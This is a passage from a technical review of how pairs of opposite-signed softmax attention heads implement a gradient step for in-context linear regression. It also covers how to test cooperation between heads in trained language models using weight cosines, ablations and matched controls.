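The single head avoids the usual bias of a smoother because the inputs are normally distributed. Weighting a standard normal distribution by $e^{\omega x^\top x_q}$ moves its mean to $\omega x_q$ and leaves its shape unchanged. With unlimited examples, the head's weighted average of $y$ is therefore $\omega\,\beta^\top x_q$, and an OV scale of $1/\omega$ recovers the rule exactly for any KQ scale.

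*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (Barnfield, Sen and Sur, 2026) contains a more general result of this kind. Its inputs combine two kinds of data that share a hidden factor, such as an image and its caption, and the correlations between the inputs change from one sequence to the next. The paper proves that no single attention layer, linear or softmax, can learn this task fully. As part of that argument, it shows that with normally distributed data and an unlimited number of examples, a softmax head makes the same predictions as its linear counterpart. Since a linear head computes a gradient step, one softmax head does too in this limit. So on normally distributed data, the pair has an advantage only when the number of examples is finite.

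The difference between a single head and a pair is easier to see with other distributions. If one-dimensional inputs were spread evenly over an interval, their weighted average could never go past its end, so a single head's predictions would bend as the query moved outwards, even with unlimited examples. A pair's predictions would stay nearly straight if $\gamma$ were small enough, because all but the linear term would be negligible.

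### Measured errors and longer inputs

He and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 40 examples, then measured the prediction error on sequences of 10 to 100. The single-head model did worse than the models with more heads, whose error curves were almost identical regardless of the number of heads. The multi-head curves also coincided with those of the plain and debiased gradient steps, and lay above that of the best possible predictor. The approximate loss implies the same ranking.

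The error of every softmax model, including the one with a single head, kept falling beyond forty examples, while the error of linear attention fell up to forty and then rose. He et al. attribute this to normalisation. A linear head adds up a contribution from each example, and its trained weights include the division by forty. With eighty examples the sum roughly doubles but the divisor stays the same, so a best step of 0.86 becomes 1.72. For a plain step of that size, the exact formula gives a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 0.24 at forty examples. Softmax weights always sum to one, so the divisor adjusts to the number of examples.

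A single softmax head also has this benefit, so it doesn't come from the opposite signs. Chen and colleagues also report that their trained model, which has one head per task, works on sequences of other lengths. Linear attention could have the benefit as well. Barnfield and colleagues define a linear head that divides by the actual number of examples, so its weights don't depend on sequence length.

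The softmax pair does not adapt completely either. Its step size stays at the value suited to forty examples, but the best step size rises towards 1 as the number of examples grows. With unlimited examples, the trained pair would still predict only 0.887 of the true signal, for an excess error of $(1 - 0.887)^2 \approx 0.013$. The trained single head would predict 0.74 of it, for an excess error of about 0.07, although a single head with a different OV scale would have no excess error in this limit.

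### How close is the pair to the best possible prediction?

The first of the three parts of He and colleagues' main theorem concerns approximation. If, for a fixed step size $\eta$, the positive and negative groups have total OV scales of $\eta/(2\gamma)$ and $-\eta/(2\gamma)$, and $\gamma$ is small enough, then with high probability the model's prediction differs from the debiased gradient step by at most a constant times $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\,\gamma\,d$, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound goes to zero with $\gamma$, so softmax heads can approximate the gradient step as closely as we like. But the bound is not very informative about the trained model, because at $\gamma = 0.127$ and $d = 5$ the expression is already about 0.66 before any constants, while typical predictions are of size 1. The close match of the measured error curves is better evidence about the trained model.

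The second part shows that, among models whose active heads share one KQ size and include both signs, the approximate loss has no minimum at any positive $\gamma$. It keeps falling as $\gamma$ approaches zero, where the predictor becomes the debiased gradient step with step size $\eta^*$. The proof also allows for extra heads that attend evenly and write a multiple of the plain average, but their best total OV scale is zero in the limit. In principle, $\gamma$ should therefore keep shrinking and $\mu$ should keep growing, but moving $\gamma$ from its trained value of 0.127 all the way to zero would lower the approximate excess error by only about 0.0001. He et al. acknowledge that they have no such optimality guarantee for the true prediction error.

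The third part compares the gradient step with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible average error when the distributions of rules and noise are known. For this task it is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients:

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X + d\,\sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs. The theorem lets $L$ and $d$ grow together with $d/L$ tending to a constant $\xi$, and requires some noise and $\sigma^2 + 1/\xi > 1$. It then bounds the ratio of the two mean squared errors:

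$$\frac{\text{error of the gradient step}}{\text{Bayes error}} \le 1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2\,(1 + \xi\sigma^2)(1 + \sigma^2 + 1/\xi)}$$

With the experiment's values, $\xi = 1/8$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 2.1. The limiting errors are 0.221 for the gradient step and 0.114 for ridge regression, a ratio of 1.94. So the inequality is fairly tight, but its guarantee is weak, since a predictor with twice the lowest possible error satisfies it. He and colleagues call the learned model nearly Bayes-optimal "up to a proportional factor".

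The unavoidable noise adds 0.1 to both errors, which brings this ratio closer to 1. Without it, the excess errors are 0.121 for the gradient step and 0.014 for ridge regression, a ratio of more than eight. As the number of examples grows, the ratio of total errors tends to 1, but the ratio of excess errors rises towards $(1+\sigma^2)/\sigma^2$, which is 11 here. The gradient step treats the inputs as if they were uncorrelated and had equal variance in every direction, which is true only on average. Ridge regression corrects for the actual spread of the forty inputs by inverting $X^\top X$. Without noise, ordinary least squares would recover the rule exactly from any five linearly independent examples, while a single gradient step would still be wrong.

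## Does the pattern survive other data, tasks and attention functions?

He et al. found heads of opposite sign in every multi-head variation they tried on their regression task, but other details of the pattern changed. With correlated inputs, a different matrix replaces the identity in the KQ circuit. With two tasks and three heads, one head can have different signs for different tasks. Theoretical work on other problems describes heads that cooperate without subtraction.

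### Other attention functions

He and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with another function $f$, making the attention weights $f(s_\ell)/\sum_m f(s_m)$. They tried $1 + Cx$, $(1 + Cx)^2$, and $1 + \tanh x$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 2. Each two-head model still learned one positive head and one negative head. Repeating the small-scale expansion of the pair with $f$ in place of the exponential gives a gradient step of size $2f'(0)\,\gamma\mu$.

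| Function | KQ scale $\gamma$ | OV scale $\mu$ | Effective step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^x$ (softmax) | 0.127 | 3.50 | 0.887 |
| $1 + \tanh x$ | 0.150 | 3.34 | 1.004 |
| $1 + Cx$, $C = 0.5$ | 0.368 | 2.40 | 0.881 |
| $1 + Cx$, $C = 0.8$ | 0.241 | 2.28 | 0.880 |
| $1 + Cx$, $C = 1$ | 0.198 | 2.22 | 0.879 |
| $(1 + Cx)^2$, $C = 0.5$ | 0.288 | 1.76 | 1.012 |
| $(1 + Cx)^2$, $C = 0.8$ | 0.181 | 1.75 | 1.013 |
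| $(1 + Cx)^2$, $C = 1$ | 0.145 | 1.74 | 1.013 |

The KQ scale varies almost threefold, while the step stays between 0.88 and 1.01. He et al. conclude that all these models learn essentially the same predictor. The agreement is even closer than the table shows, because the slope at zero overstates the step for functions that curve. With many examples, a pair that uses the square multiplies the true value at the query by $\eta/(1 + C^2\gamma^2\|x_q\|^2)$, where $\eta$ is the step in the table. This multiplier is 0.88 at $\|x_q\|^2 = 7$, the average squared length when longer queries are given more weight, as they are in the squared error. The same correction for $1 + \tanh x$ gives 0.88, and the theoretical best step is 0.879.

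The function $1 + Cx$ also helps to explain why two heads are needed at all. Its attention weights can be negative, since $1 + C\gamma s$ falls below zero for a sufficiently negative score. Yet the model still learns an opposite-signed pair, so positive weights can't be the whole reason for one. What remains is the normalisation. Weights that sum to one always bring in the plain average of the $y$ values, and a second head can subtract it. With this function the pair's output is

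$$\frac{1}{1 - C^2\gamma^2\bar{s}^2}\cdot\frac{2C\gamma\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(s_\ell - \bar{s})$$

which is the debiased gradient step times a factor that is typically within one percent of 1.

The prediction errors of all these models closely follow those of gradient descent, although the squared function deviates slightly when there are few examples. He and colleagues expect their approximation theorem to extend to any normalised function with a similar slope at zero, but have not proved this. They also report that with $1 + \tanh x$ the KQ scale rises and then falls during training, as it does with softmax, while the scales follow more complicated paths with the other functions.

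### Correlated inputs

In the baseline task, the coordinates of $x$ are independent. He et al. also trained a two-head model on inputs whose coordinates $i$ and $j$ have correlation $0.5^{|i-j|}$. The OV scales kept their opposite signs and changed little in size. The KQ blocks were again opposed, but now equalled $\gamma\,\Omega$ and $-\gamma\,\Omega$, where $\Omega$ has sizeable off-diagonal entries. Each head still has a clear sign because $\Omega$ is positive definite, meaning that $x^\top \Omega\, x$ is positive for every nonzero $x$.

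The prediction is then approximately

$$\hat{y}_q \approx \frac{2\gamma\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar{x})^\top\,\Omega\, x_q$$

This is a preconditioned gradient step, which means a gradient step multiplied by a fixed matrix. A plain step gives too much weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and there are unlimited examples, choosing $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$ corrects this exactly. With $L$ examples, the best matrix for an uncentred step is the inverse of

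$$\tilde{\Sigma} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{L}\Big)\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + d\sigma^2}{L}\, I$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. He et al. prove that this choice is best, but they only conjecture that the softmax pair learns it. Earlier work proved that linear attention learns it.

Their evidence for the conjecture is a visual comparison of the trained matrix with both candidates. Entries two places off the diagonal are exactly zero in $\Sigma^{-1}$, but small and nonzero in the trained matrix, as they are in $\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}$. With the experiment's values, $\tilde{\Sigma} = 1.025\,\Sigma + 0.1375\,I$, and these entries of $\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}$ are about −0.03, compared with about 1.26 in the middle of the diagonal. So the evidence depends partly on very small entries. The opposite signs are visible directly in the weights and don't depend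 on the conjecture.

### Two tasks with one to four heads

He et al. then gave every example two outputs. The inputs have six coordinates. The first output depends on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6, so the tasks share coordinates 3 and 4. They again used forty examples, with noise variance 0.1. After training, each head has six KQ scales, one per coordinate, and two OV scales, one per task.

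With one head, the KQ scale is about 0.5 on the two shared coordinates and 0.42 on the other four, and both tasks use the same OV scale.

With two heads, the model learns a single opposite-signed pair that serves both tasks. The KQ scales have sizes of about 0.13 on the shared coordinates and 0.12 on the rest, so each prediction also draws on two irrelevant coordinates. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, where the tasks share no coordinates, each head takes one task instead. Adapting the approximate loss to this task suggests that the model shares a pair because doing so lowers the excess error per task, which is about 0.10 with a shared pair and 0.16 with one head per task. The same calculation gives a best ratio of 0.91 between the smaller and larger KQ scales, close to the trained ratio of about 0.92.

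With four heads, each task gets its own opposite-signed pair. Each pair's KQ scales are zero on the coordinates its task doesn't use, and its OV scale is zero for the other task. The approximate excess error per task falls to 0.07.

Three heads are too few to form two separate pairs, and in the run that He et al. describe, all three contribute to both tasks. Head 1 is negative, head 2 is positive, and head 3 is negative for the first task but positive for the second. He et al. call this superposition, meaning that several functions share the same components. The round numbers below, which are not the trained values, show how it can work.

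| | KQ, coordinates 1–2 | KQ, coordinates 3–4 | KQ, coordinates 5–6 | OV, task 1 | OV, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3 | −6 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Head 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −3 | 3 |

For each task the OV scales sum to zero, which removes the plain average. The gradient step for a group of coordinates is the sum, over all heads, of each head's KQ scale times its OV scale. For task 1, this is 0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for coordinates 1–2 and also 0.9 for coordinates 3–4. For coordinates 5–6 it is 0.3 + 0 − 0.3 = 0, so they correctly contribute nothing. Task 2 works the same way, with coordinates 1–2 and 5–6 exchanged.

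No two heads in this table form an opposite-signed pair, even though both tasks depend on subtraction. Sign-matching also fails in part of head 3, whose KQ and OV scales for task 1 have the same sign on coordinates 1–2 but opposite signs on coordinates 5–6, where it cancels head 1's contribution. In a model like this, a head's sign depends on its role in a particular task.

Counting the constraints suggests that tasks could need many fewer heads if they shared them. Each task needs a set of OV scales that sums to zero, and $N + 1$ heads allow $N$ independent sets. To first order in the KQ scales, $N + 1$ heads are therefore enough for $N$ separate gradient steps, whereas separate pairs would take $2N$. However, the second-order terms, which cancel in a mirrored pair, need not cancel when heads are shared. He and colleagues expect superposition whenever there are more than two heads but fewer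 than $2N$, though they tested only three heads on two tasks, and the learned weights varied between runs.

### Heads that cooperate without subtracting

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study a task in which two heads divide the work. Points come from two clusters with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$, and noise shifts every point. Given a noisy point $z$ and an unlimited supply of other noisy points, the model has to estimate where $z$ was before the noise. For round clusters of equal spread whose centres are equally far from the origin, the best estimate is

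$$(1-\rho)\,z + \rho\,\big(p_1 m_1 + p_2 m_2\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the noise's share of the variance within a cluster and $p_k$ is the probability that $z$ came from cluster $k$. One softmax head can produce the right probabilities, but its single OV circuit then multiplies both parts of the estimate by the same matrix. Gabet and colleagues prove that one head is enough only when $\rho$ is one half, while two heads are always enough.

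In their training example, the centres are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and $\rho = 0.8$. In their construction, each head produces one coordinate of the answer. Both heads use the same probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model adds the heads' outputs. For centres at opposite points, they use a different construction that partly resembles a mirrored pair. Each head's circuits have a shared part and a part with opposite signs in the two heads. Here too, minus signs in both circuits of a head cancel in their product.

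A pair that computes a gradient step would fail at this task because its output is linear in $z$, and Gabet and colleagues show that every linear function has a higher error than the best estimate. Choosing between clusters requires attention that changes sharply with the query, whereas the regression pair works by keeping attention almost even. In-context linear regression doesn't require this selection, and *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that training a softmax layer on it reaches the Bayes-optimal error with unlimited examples. Gabet and colleagues also trained a two-head model on the clusters, and its excess error fell close to zero. They tracked only the error in that run, so we can't tell from it whether the trained heads split the computation as the construction does.

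*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) also uses attention to select tokens. The input mixes tokens from several documents, each token carries a tag for its document, and the query contains one of those tags. In the paper's construction, attention concentrates on tokens with the matching tag, and later computation uses averages over those tokens. A negative head would favor the tokens least like the query and so retrieve the wrong documents, which leaves no obvious use for one in this construction.

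*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) examines heads whose outputs the model averages. The model has to recover the one token in each sequence that contains a signal, while the rest are noise. In one version, the signal has a constant component and another whose sign flips at random between sequences. During training, all the heads first align with the constant component, then move apart along the flipping one, which lets different heads respond to different signs. Their attention preferences can then be opposed along that component, but the model adds their outputs with the same sign, so there is no subtraction.

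Superfluous heads also behave differently in this task. A softmax head can't switch off, so it adds noise to the average even when the sequence contains nothing relevant to it. Learned OV scales help only partly, because they are the same for every input, while a head's usefulness varies between sequences. Sagitova and colleagues show that softmax is generally suboptimal here, and that a version that normalises each head by the scores of all heads reaches the lowest possible error. The dummy heads in the regression models don't have this problem, because they are superfluous on every sequence and a fixed OV scale of zero removes their output completely.

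### Rules with a non-zero mean

The hidden rules in the regression task average to zero, so zero is a natural starting point for gradient descent. If the rules instead scatter around a known rule $b_0$, a better prediction starts from there:

$$\hat{y}_q = b_0^\top x_q + \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_\ell \big(y_\ell - b_0^\top x_\ell\big)\,x_\ell^\top x_q$$

The term $b_0^\top x_q$ depends only on the query. In He and colleagues' models, the query doesn't attend to itself, so the heads can estimate this term only from the examples' inputs. With five dimensions and forty examples, the best such estimate in the linear regime has a squared error of about $0.13\,\|b_0\|^2$, on top of the usual error.

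Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that linear attention alone can't eliminate an error of this kind. Adding a linear feed-forward layer brings the model close to the Bayes optimum. That makes sense, since a feed-forward layer acts on the query's own vector and can compute $b_0^\top x_q$ directly.

*The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra heads don't solve the problem either. In linear attention with several heads, a non-zero mean breaks the equivalence with one gradient step. The remaining error depends on the initial guess for the query's answer, which is the placeholder zero in the models of He and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also tested two pretrained language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a standard sentence-similarity benchmark. Including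 an initial guess in the prompt consistently lowered the squared error. This fits the idea that these models use a starting point, but the test measured their predictions and didn't identify any heads.

These findings limit the gradient-descent interpretation more than the sign pattern. Linear attention has no sign pattern, and a softmax model would still benefit from subtracting the plain average of the $y$ values, which varies even more between sequences when $b_0$ is large.

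### Nonlinear targets, more layers and real text

He and colleagues leave nonlinear regression and models with two or more layers to future work. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the hidden rule is nonlinear, a linear attention model learns only the linear part of the rule, and the rest acts like additional noise. An opposite-signed pair with small KQ scales should behave similarly, because it computes nearly the same thing as linear attention.

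A purely quadratic rule would be a more severe test. Suppose $y = (\beta^\top x)^2$, with normally distributed inputs and unlimited examples. A head with KQ scale $\omega$ then averages the $y$ values to

$$\|\beta\|^2 + \omega^2\,(\beta^\top x_q)^2$$

Reversing the sign of $\omega$ doesn't change a head's average, so a mirrored pair would always predict zero. Three heads with KQ scales $\omega$, $-\omega$ and 0 and OV scales $\mu$, $\mu$ and $-2\mu$ would output $2\mu\,\omega^2(\beta^\top x_q)^2$, which equals the target $(\beta^\top x_q)^2$ if $\mu = 1/(2\omega^2)$. The OV scales still sum to zero, but the head with the negative KQ scale has a positive OV scale, which violates sign-matching. If training produced this solution, it would show that sign-matching comes from the linear task and not from softmax attention in general.

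The models of He and colleagues also have no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. Adding layer normalisation could matter a great deal, because it would rescale vectors that each contain both $x$ and $y$. An example's attention score would then depend on its $y$, and the values that the heads average would no longer be linear in $y$.

The regression input also differs from ordinary text because it stores each $x$ with its $y$ at a single position, so a head that matches $x$ can immediately read $y$. In text, a question and its answer occupy separate tokens, so an earlier layer would have to bring them together.

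## How can cooperation between two heads be tested in a trained model?

Two heads cooperate when together they compute something useful that neither could compute alone. In the two-head regression model, four numbers are enough to determine whether the heads cooperate. In a pretrained language model, researchers have to combine a comparison of the heads' weights with ablation, which measures how much worse the model gets without one or both heads. Comparing weights is a good way to find candidate pairs. Ablation shows whether the model depends on a pair, but the usual way of interpreting the result can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two heads.

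### Comparing the circuits

The simplest weight test is the matrix cosine:

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The cosine is 1 if $B$ is a positive multiple of $A$, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. We calculate it once for the KQ products and once for the OV products. A mirrored pair scores −1 on both and a duplicated head scores 1 on both, so multiplying the two cosines would give 1 in either case. The cosine also doesn't depend on the size of either matrix, so we compare the norms separately.

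A small negative cosine between two heads can still be far from what chance would produce. If we rotate one head's input and output directions at random, its cosine with another head averages zero, with a standard deviation of exactly $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, $D$ is 768, so a cosine of −0.05 is about 38 standard deviations below zero.

Random matrices are too weak a baseline, because trained heads aren't oriented at random. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measured how strongly the output directions of earlier components align with the input directions of later ones in seven language models. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from chance, some much more aligned and others much less. This measure has no sign and compares heads in different layers, so it can't detect a mirrored pair. But the result suggests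 that almost any two trained heads could look unusual compared with random matrices.

A better baseline is the other pairs in the same layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 66 pairs per layer and 792 in total. The most negative of 792 cosines will look impressive even if no heads cooperate. Wang faces the same problem with billions of pairs and controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported pairs.

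### Directions that inputs occupy

A plain cosine gives every entry of a matrix equal weight, including entries that never affect the output. The models of He and colleagues have many such entries, and training still changes them. If the six irrelevant entries in each head's KQ circuit are as large as the diagonal ones but unrelated between the heads, a pair whose relevant entries are perfectly mirrored has a KQ cosine of −0.45. In the OV circuit, 30 of the 36 entries are irrelevant. If they have a typical size of 1, the cosine is only −0.29, even though the OV scales are exactly opposed.

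We can correct for this by weighting the directions by how much the inputs vary along them. Let $C_K$ be the covariance of the vectors a head attends to, and $C_Q$ the average of $zz^\top$ over the vectors it attends from. We replace the sum in the cosine with

$$\langle A, B\rangle = \mathrm{tr}\left(A^\top C_K\, B\, C_Q\right)$$

and define the norms the same way. If the two sets of vectors vary independently, the result is the correlation between the two heads' attention scores. In the regression model, the irrelevant KQ entries then drop out. For the OV circuit, we weight the inputs in the same way and keep only output directions that affect something later, which in the regression model means the one slot that holds the prediction.

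A head's sign can also differ between kinds of input. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to places that don't match. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

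The head's weights show the reversal directly. The mean cosine between countries and their own cities is 0.17 before the head's query and key matrices are applied and −0.47 afterwards. For cities in other countries, the mean cosine afterwards is close to zero. On these inputs the head behaves somewhat like a negative head in the regression models. However, the pattern was much harder to find in ordinary text, and a reversed preference in one head does not show that the head is part of a pair.

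### Complications in real models

Heads in language models have low rank. In GPT-2 Small, each head's KQ product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, so two heads can be mirrored only if they use nearly the same 64 dimensions on each side. We can check this without building the large matrices, because the sum in the cosine equals $\mathrm{tr}\big((K_1K_2^\top)(Q_2Q_1^\top)\big)$, which involves only 64 × 64 products.

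Many models also add learned constants, called biases, to the queries and keys. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) folds such biases into enlarged KQ and OV matrices. The query and key biases add three terms to each attention score, but only $z_i^\top K^\top b_Q$, where $b_Q$ is the query bias, depends on the position being attended to. The softmax cancels the other two. A mirrored pair should therefore reverse this term as well as the KQ product.

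Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The attention score depends on the distance $n$ between two positions through a rotation $R_n$, so a head has a separate circuit $K^\top R_n Q$ for every distance. Two heads may oppose each other at one distance and not at another, so we should compare them at the distances over which they attend. If the heads have the same $K$ and exactly opposite $Q$, they oppose each other at every distance.

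The rescaling in layer normalisation doesn't change any signs. Layer normalisation then multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned gain. These gains are the same for every head in the layer, but they give some directions more weight, so we have to multiply them into the query, key and value matrices before taking cosines.

With grouped-query attention, a mirrored pair within one group must have $Q_2 \approx -Q_1$ and $O_2 \approx -O_1$, provided that the shared $K$ and $V$ have full rank. Sharing these matrices also makes large cosines more likely by chance. With a residual stream of length 4,096 and a head width of 128, the standard deviation of the KQ cosine expected by chance rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0014, even if the keys weight all 128 directions equally. We should therefore compare a pair within one group only with other pairs whose two heads share a group.

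### Removing one head, then both

The standard ablation test removes each head separately, then both together, and compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. If the joint effect is larger, researchers usually conclude that the heads are redundant, because each compensated for the loss of the other. If it is smaller, the heads seem to depend on each other, since removing the first already eliminates much of what the second contributes.

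This reasoning has a weakness when the heads are in the same layer. Their outputs add, so their joint effect at the layer's output is exactly the sum of their individual effects. Any difference from that sum comes from later layers, for example through self-repair, or from how we measure error.

The regression model has no later layers, so only the error measure is left. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the heads' outputs. The squared errors with both heads, with either one and with neither are $(y - f_1 - f_2)^2$, $(y - f_1)^2$, $(y - f_2)^2$ and $y^2$. Expanding them gives

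$$\text{joint effect} - \text{sum of single effects} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_1 f_2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The test therefore shows only whether the two outputs tend to have the same sign. Heads with the same output look redundant, and heads with opposite outputs look dependent, whether or not they compute anything useful together.

### The test on the two-head regression model

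He and colleagues don't report removing a head in their main text or in their appendix of further experiments. (Their "ablation study" replaces the softmax with other functions.) But we can estimate the effect of removing one by putting the trained scales, 0.1267 and 3.5006, into their approximate loss. The errors in the table are calculated this way rather than measured, and they include the unavoidable noise of 0.1.

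| Change | Examples | Error, intact | Error, one head changed | Error, both changed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output set to zero | 40 | 0.221 | 0.775 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Attention made even | 40 | 0.221 | 0.438 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Output set to zero | 100 | 0.156 | 0.556 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In the first row, removing one head more than triples the error, because the remaining head makes only half of the gradient step and nothing cancels its multiple of the plain average. Removing both heads makes the model always predict zero, and the error is 1.1. The effect of removing both is smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so under the standard interpretation the heads depend on each other.

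Zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here if we take the mean over many sequences, because a rule and its negative are equally likely and each head's average output is therefore zero. Averaging a head's output over many queries in the same sequence instead gives nearly what the head would write with even attention, which is the plain average of the $y$ values times its OV scale. The second row of the table shows this ablation. Replacing one head this way does much less damage than zeroing it, because the replacement still cancels the plain average. The joint effect is now twice the sum of the single effects, so the same two heads look redundant.

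The test result also depends on the length of the input. With a hundred examples, which is within the range He and colleagues tested, the plain average is less noisy and the parts of the outputs that agree matter more. By the approximate loss, the joint effect becomes larger than the sum at about 63 examples. The pair has the same weights and works the same way in all three rows.

In larger models, testing heads in pairs can miss how the work is divided among them. If the two negative heads of the four-head model share the subtraction equally, removing one raises the error by about 0.14, and removing both raises it by 0.55. The two are redundant with each other, but as a group they are indispensable to the positive head.

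### Matched controls

Removing any two heads may harm a language model, so harm from removing a suspected pair isn't enough to show that its heads cooperate. The suspected pair should be compared with other pairs from the same layer, since damage can vary a lot between layers. These control pairs should also write outputs of similar size and, with grouped-query attention, share keys and values in the same way. The test is whether the gap between the effect of removing both heads and the sum of their separate effects is unusual for that layer. If a layer has 66 pairs, the suspected pair has a one in 66 chance of ranking first by luck.

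Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put this kind of comparison on a fixed scale. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong, in the model Gemma-2. They removed small sets of directions from the residual stream and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Their score is

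$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}$$

where "random" means removing the same number of random directions and "full" means setting the whole layer to zero. For heads, random pairs from the same layer could supply the lower end of the scale and removal of all the layer's heads the upper end.

They also tested the reverse intervention by adding eight directions to a neutral run, which reproduced 98%, 86% and 40% of the shift in behaviour for three styles of sycophancy. But removing such directions from sycophantic runs scored below 7% on the scale above. Components can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it, so a test of cooperation should try both adding and removing them.

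Larger groups raise the same problem. Wang used the weights to sort heads into communities, one of which contains all five known induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Removing the whole community destroyed 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. This is strong evidence that the community does the copying, but it doesn't show that the heads depend on one another. The result would be much the same if any one of the induction heads could do the copying alone. Wang also compared the communities with matched random controls, which rules out that any group of that size would have such an effect. To tell cooperation from redundancy, we also need to remove parts of the community.

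### Telling cooperation from similar patterns

A more informative test is to remove one head and check whether adjusting the other's OV scale recovers the lost performance. In the two-head regression model, the best adjustment lowers the remaining head's OV scale from 3.50 to 2.76. This reduces the error only from 0.775 to 0.750, still far above the intact model's 0.221. In the four-head model, which has two equal negative heads, removing one and doubling the OV scale of the other restores the original predictions exactly. Unlike the comparison with the sum, this test still distinguishes the two cases at a hundred examples.

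Removing a head has a different effect when two heads merely disagree. Suppose they favour different next tokens, and each is right on some texts. Removing a head improves the prediction on texts where that head is wrong, so we should look at each kind of input separately instead of averaging over all of them. For the regression pair, there is no obvious kind of input on which removing either head would help. Even when the plain average of the $y$ values is near zero, the remaining head makes only half the gradient step, and when that average is large, the head adds a large error.

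Accidental anti-alignment means that two heads have negative cosines but don't work together. We should suspect it if the cosines are typical for the layer, if they shrink toward zero when we weight the directions by the inputs, or if ablating the pair has the same effect as ablating controls. A stricter test is to replace the second head with the exact mirror image of the first. This barely changes the regression model's predictions, but it would damage a model whose heads are only loosely opposed.

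| | Weights | Effect of removing one head | Can the other head recover after rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating opposite-signed pair | Both cosines strongly negative on directions that inputs occupy | Performance drops | No |
| Redundant heads | Often both cosines positive | Small drop, or one that rescaling repairs | Yes |
| Plain disagreement | No fixed pattern | Better on some kinds of input, worse on others | Only partly, since each head is right on different inputs |
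| Accidental anti-alignment | Negative, but not unusual for the layer | Same as for control heads | No consistent result |

None of these ablations measures how useful a second head is in general. Removing a head from the trained pair raises the error by 0.55, but a model trained with one head from the start would have an error of about 0.37, only 0.15 higher than the pair's. The rest of the increase occurs because the remaining head learned its weights alongside a partner.

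### Are whole heads the right unit?

All these tests assume that a head does one job. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head that does at least three: it connects the two halves of split years such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to a previous one. Two heads could cooperate on one such job and work independently on the rest, in which case averaging over ordinary text would dilute the effect.

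Ahmad and colleagues split each circuit in GPT-2 Small's heads into singular directions, which are independent input-output channels ordered by strength. On a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, they kept about 9% of the directions and replaced the rest with activations from altered prompts. The reduced model gave the same answer as the full one 77% of the time, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task about comparing numbers, they kept about 5%, and the answers matched 33% of the time. So a small set of directions reproduces much of the model's behaviour on some tasks but not all.

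The cosine test can miss heads that mirror each other in only a few directions. If two heads' KQ circuits each have 64 equally strong directions, and the second head reverses four of the first head's directions and shares none of the others, the cosine is only −0.06. To detect this partial mirroring, we can test each singular direction of the first head separately. For a direction with input vectors $u$ and $v$ and strength $\sigma$, we calculate $u^\top KQ^{(2)} v$. The second head mirrors that direction if the result is close to $-\sigma$.

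Several heads may also share a single job, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer of an 18-layer language model, with 100,000 features that each move information using their own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the substitute typically needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer as closely as before.

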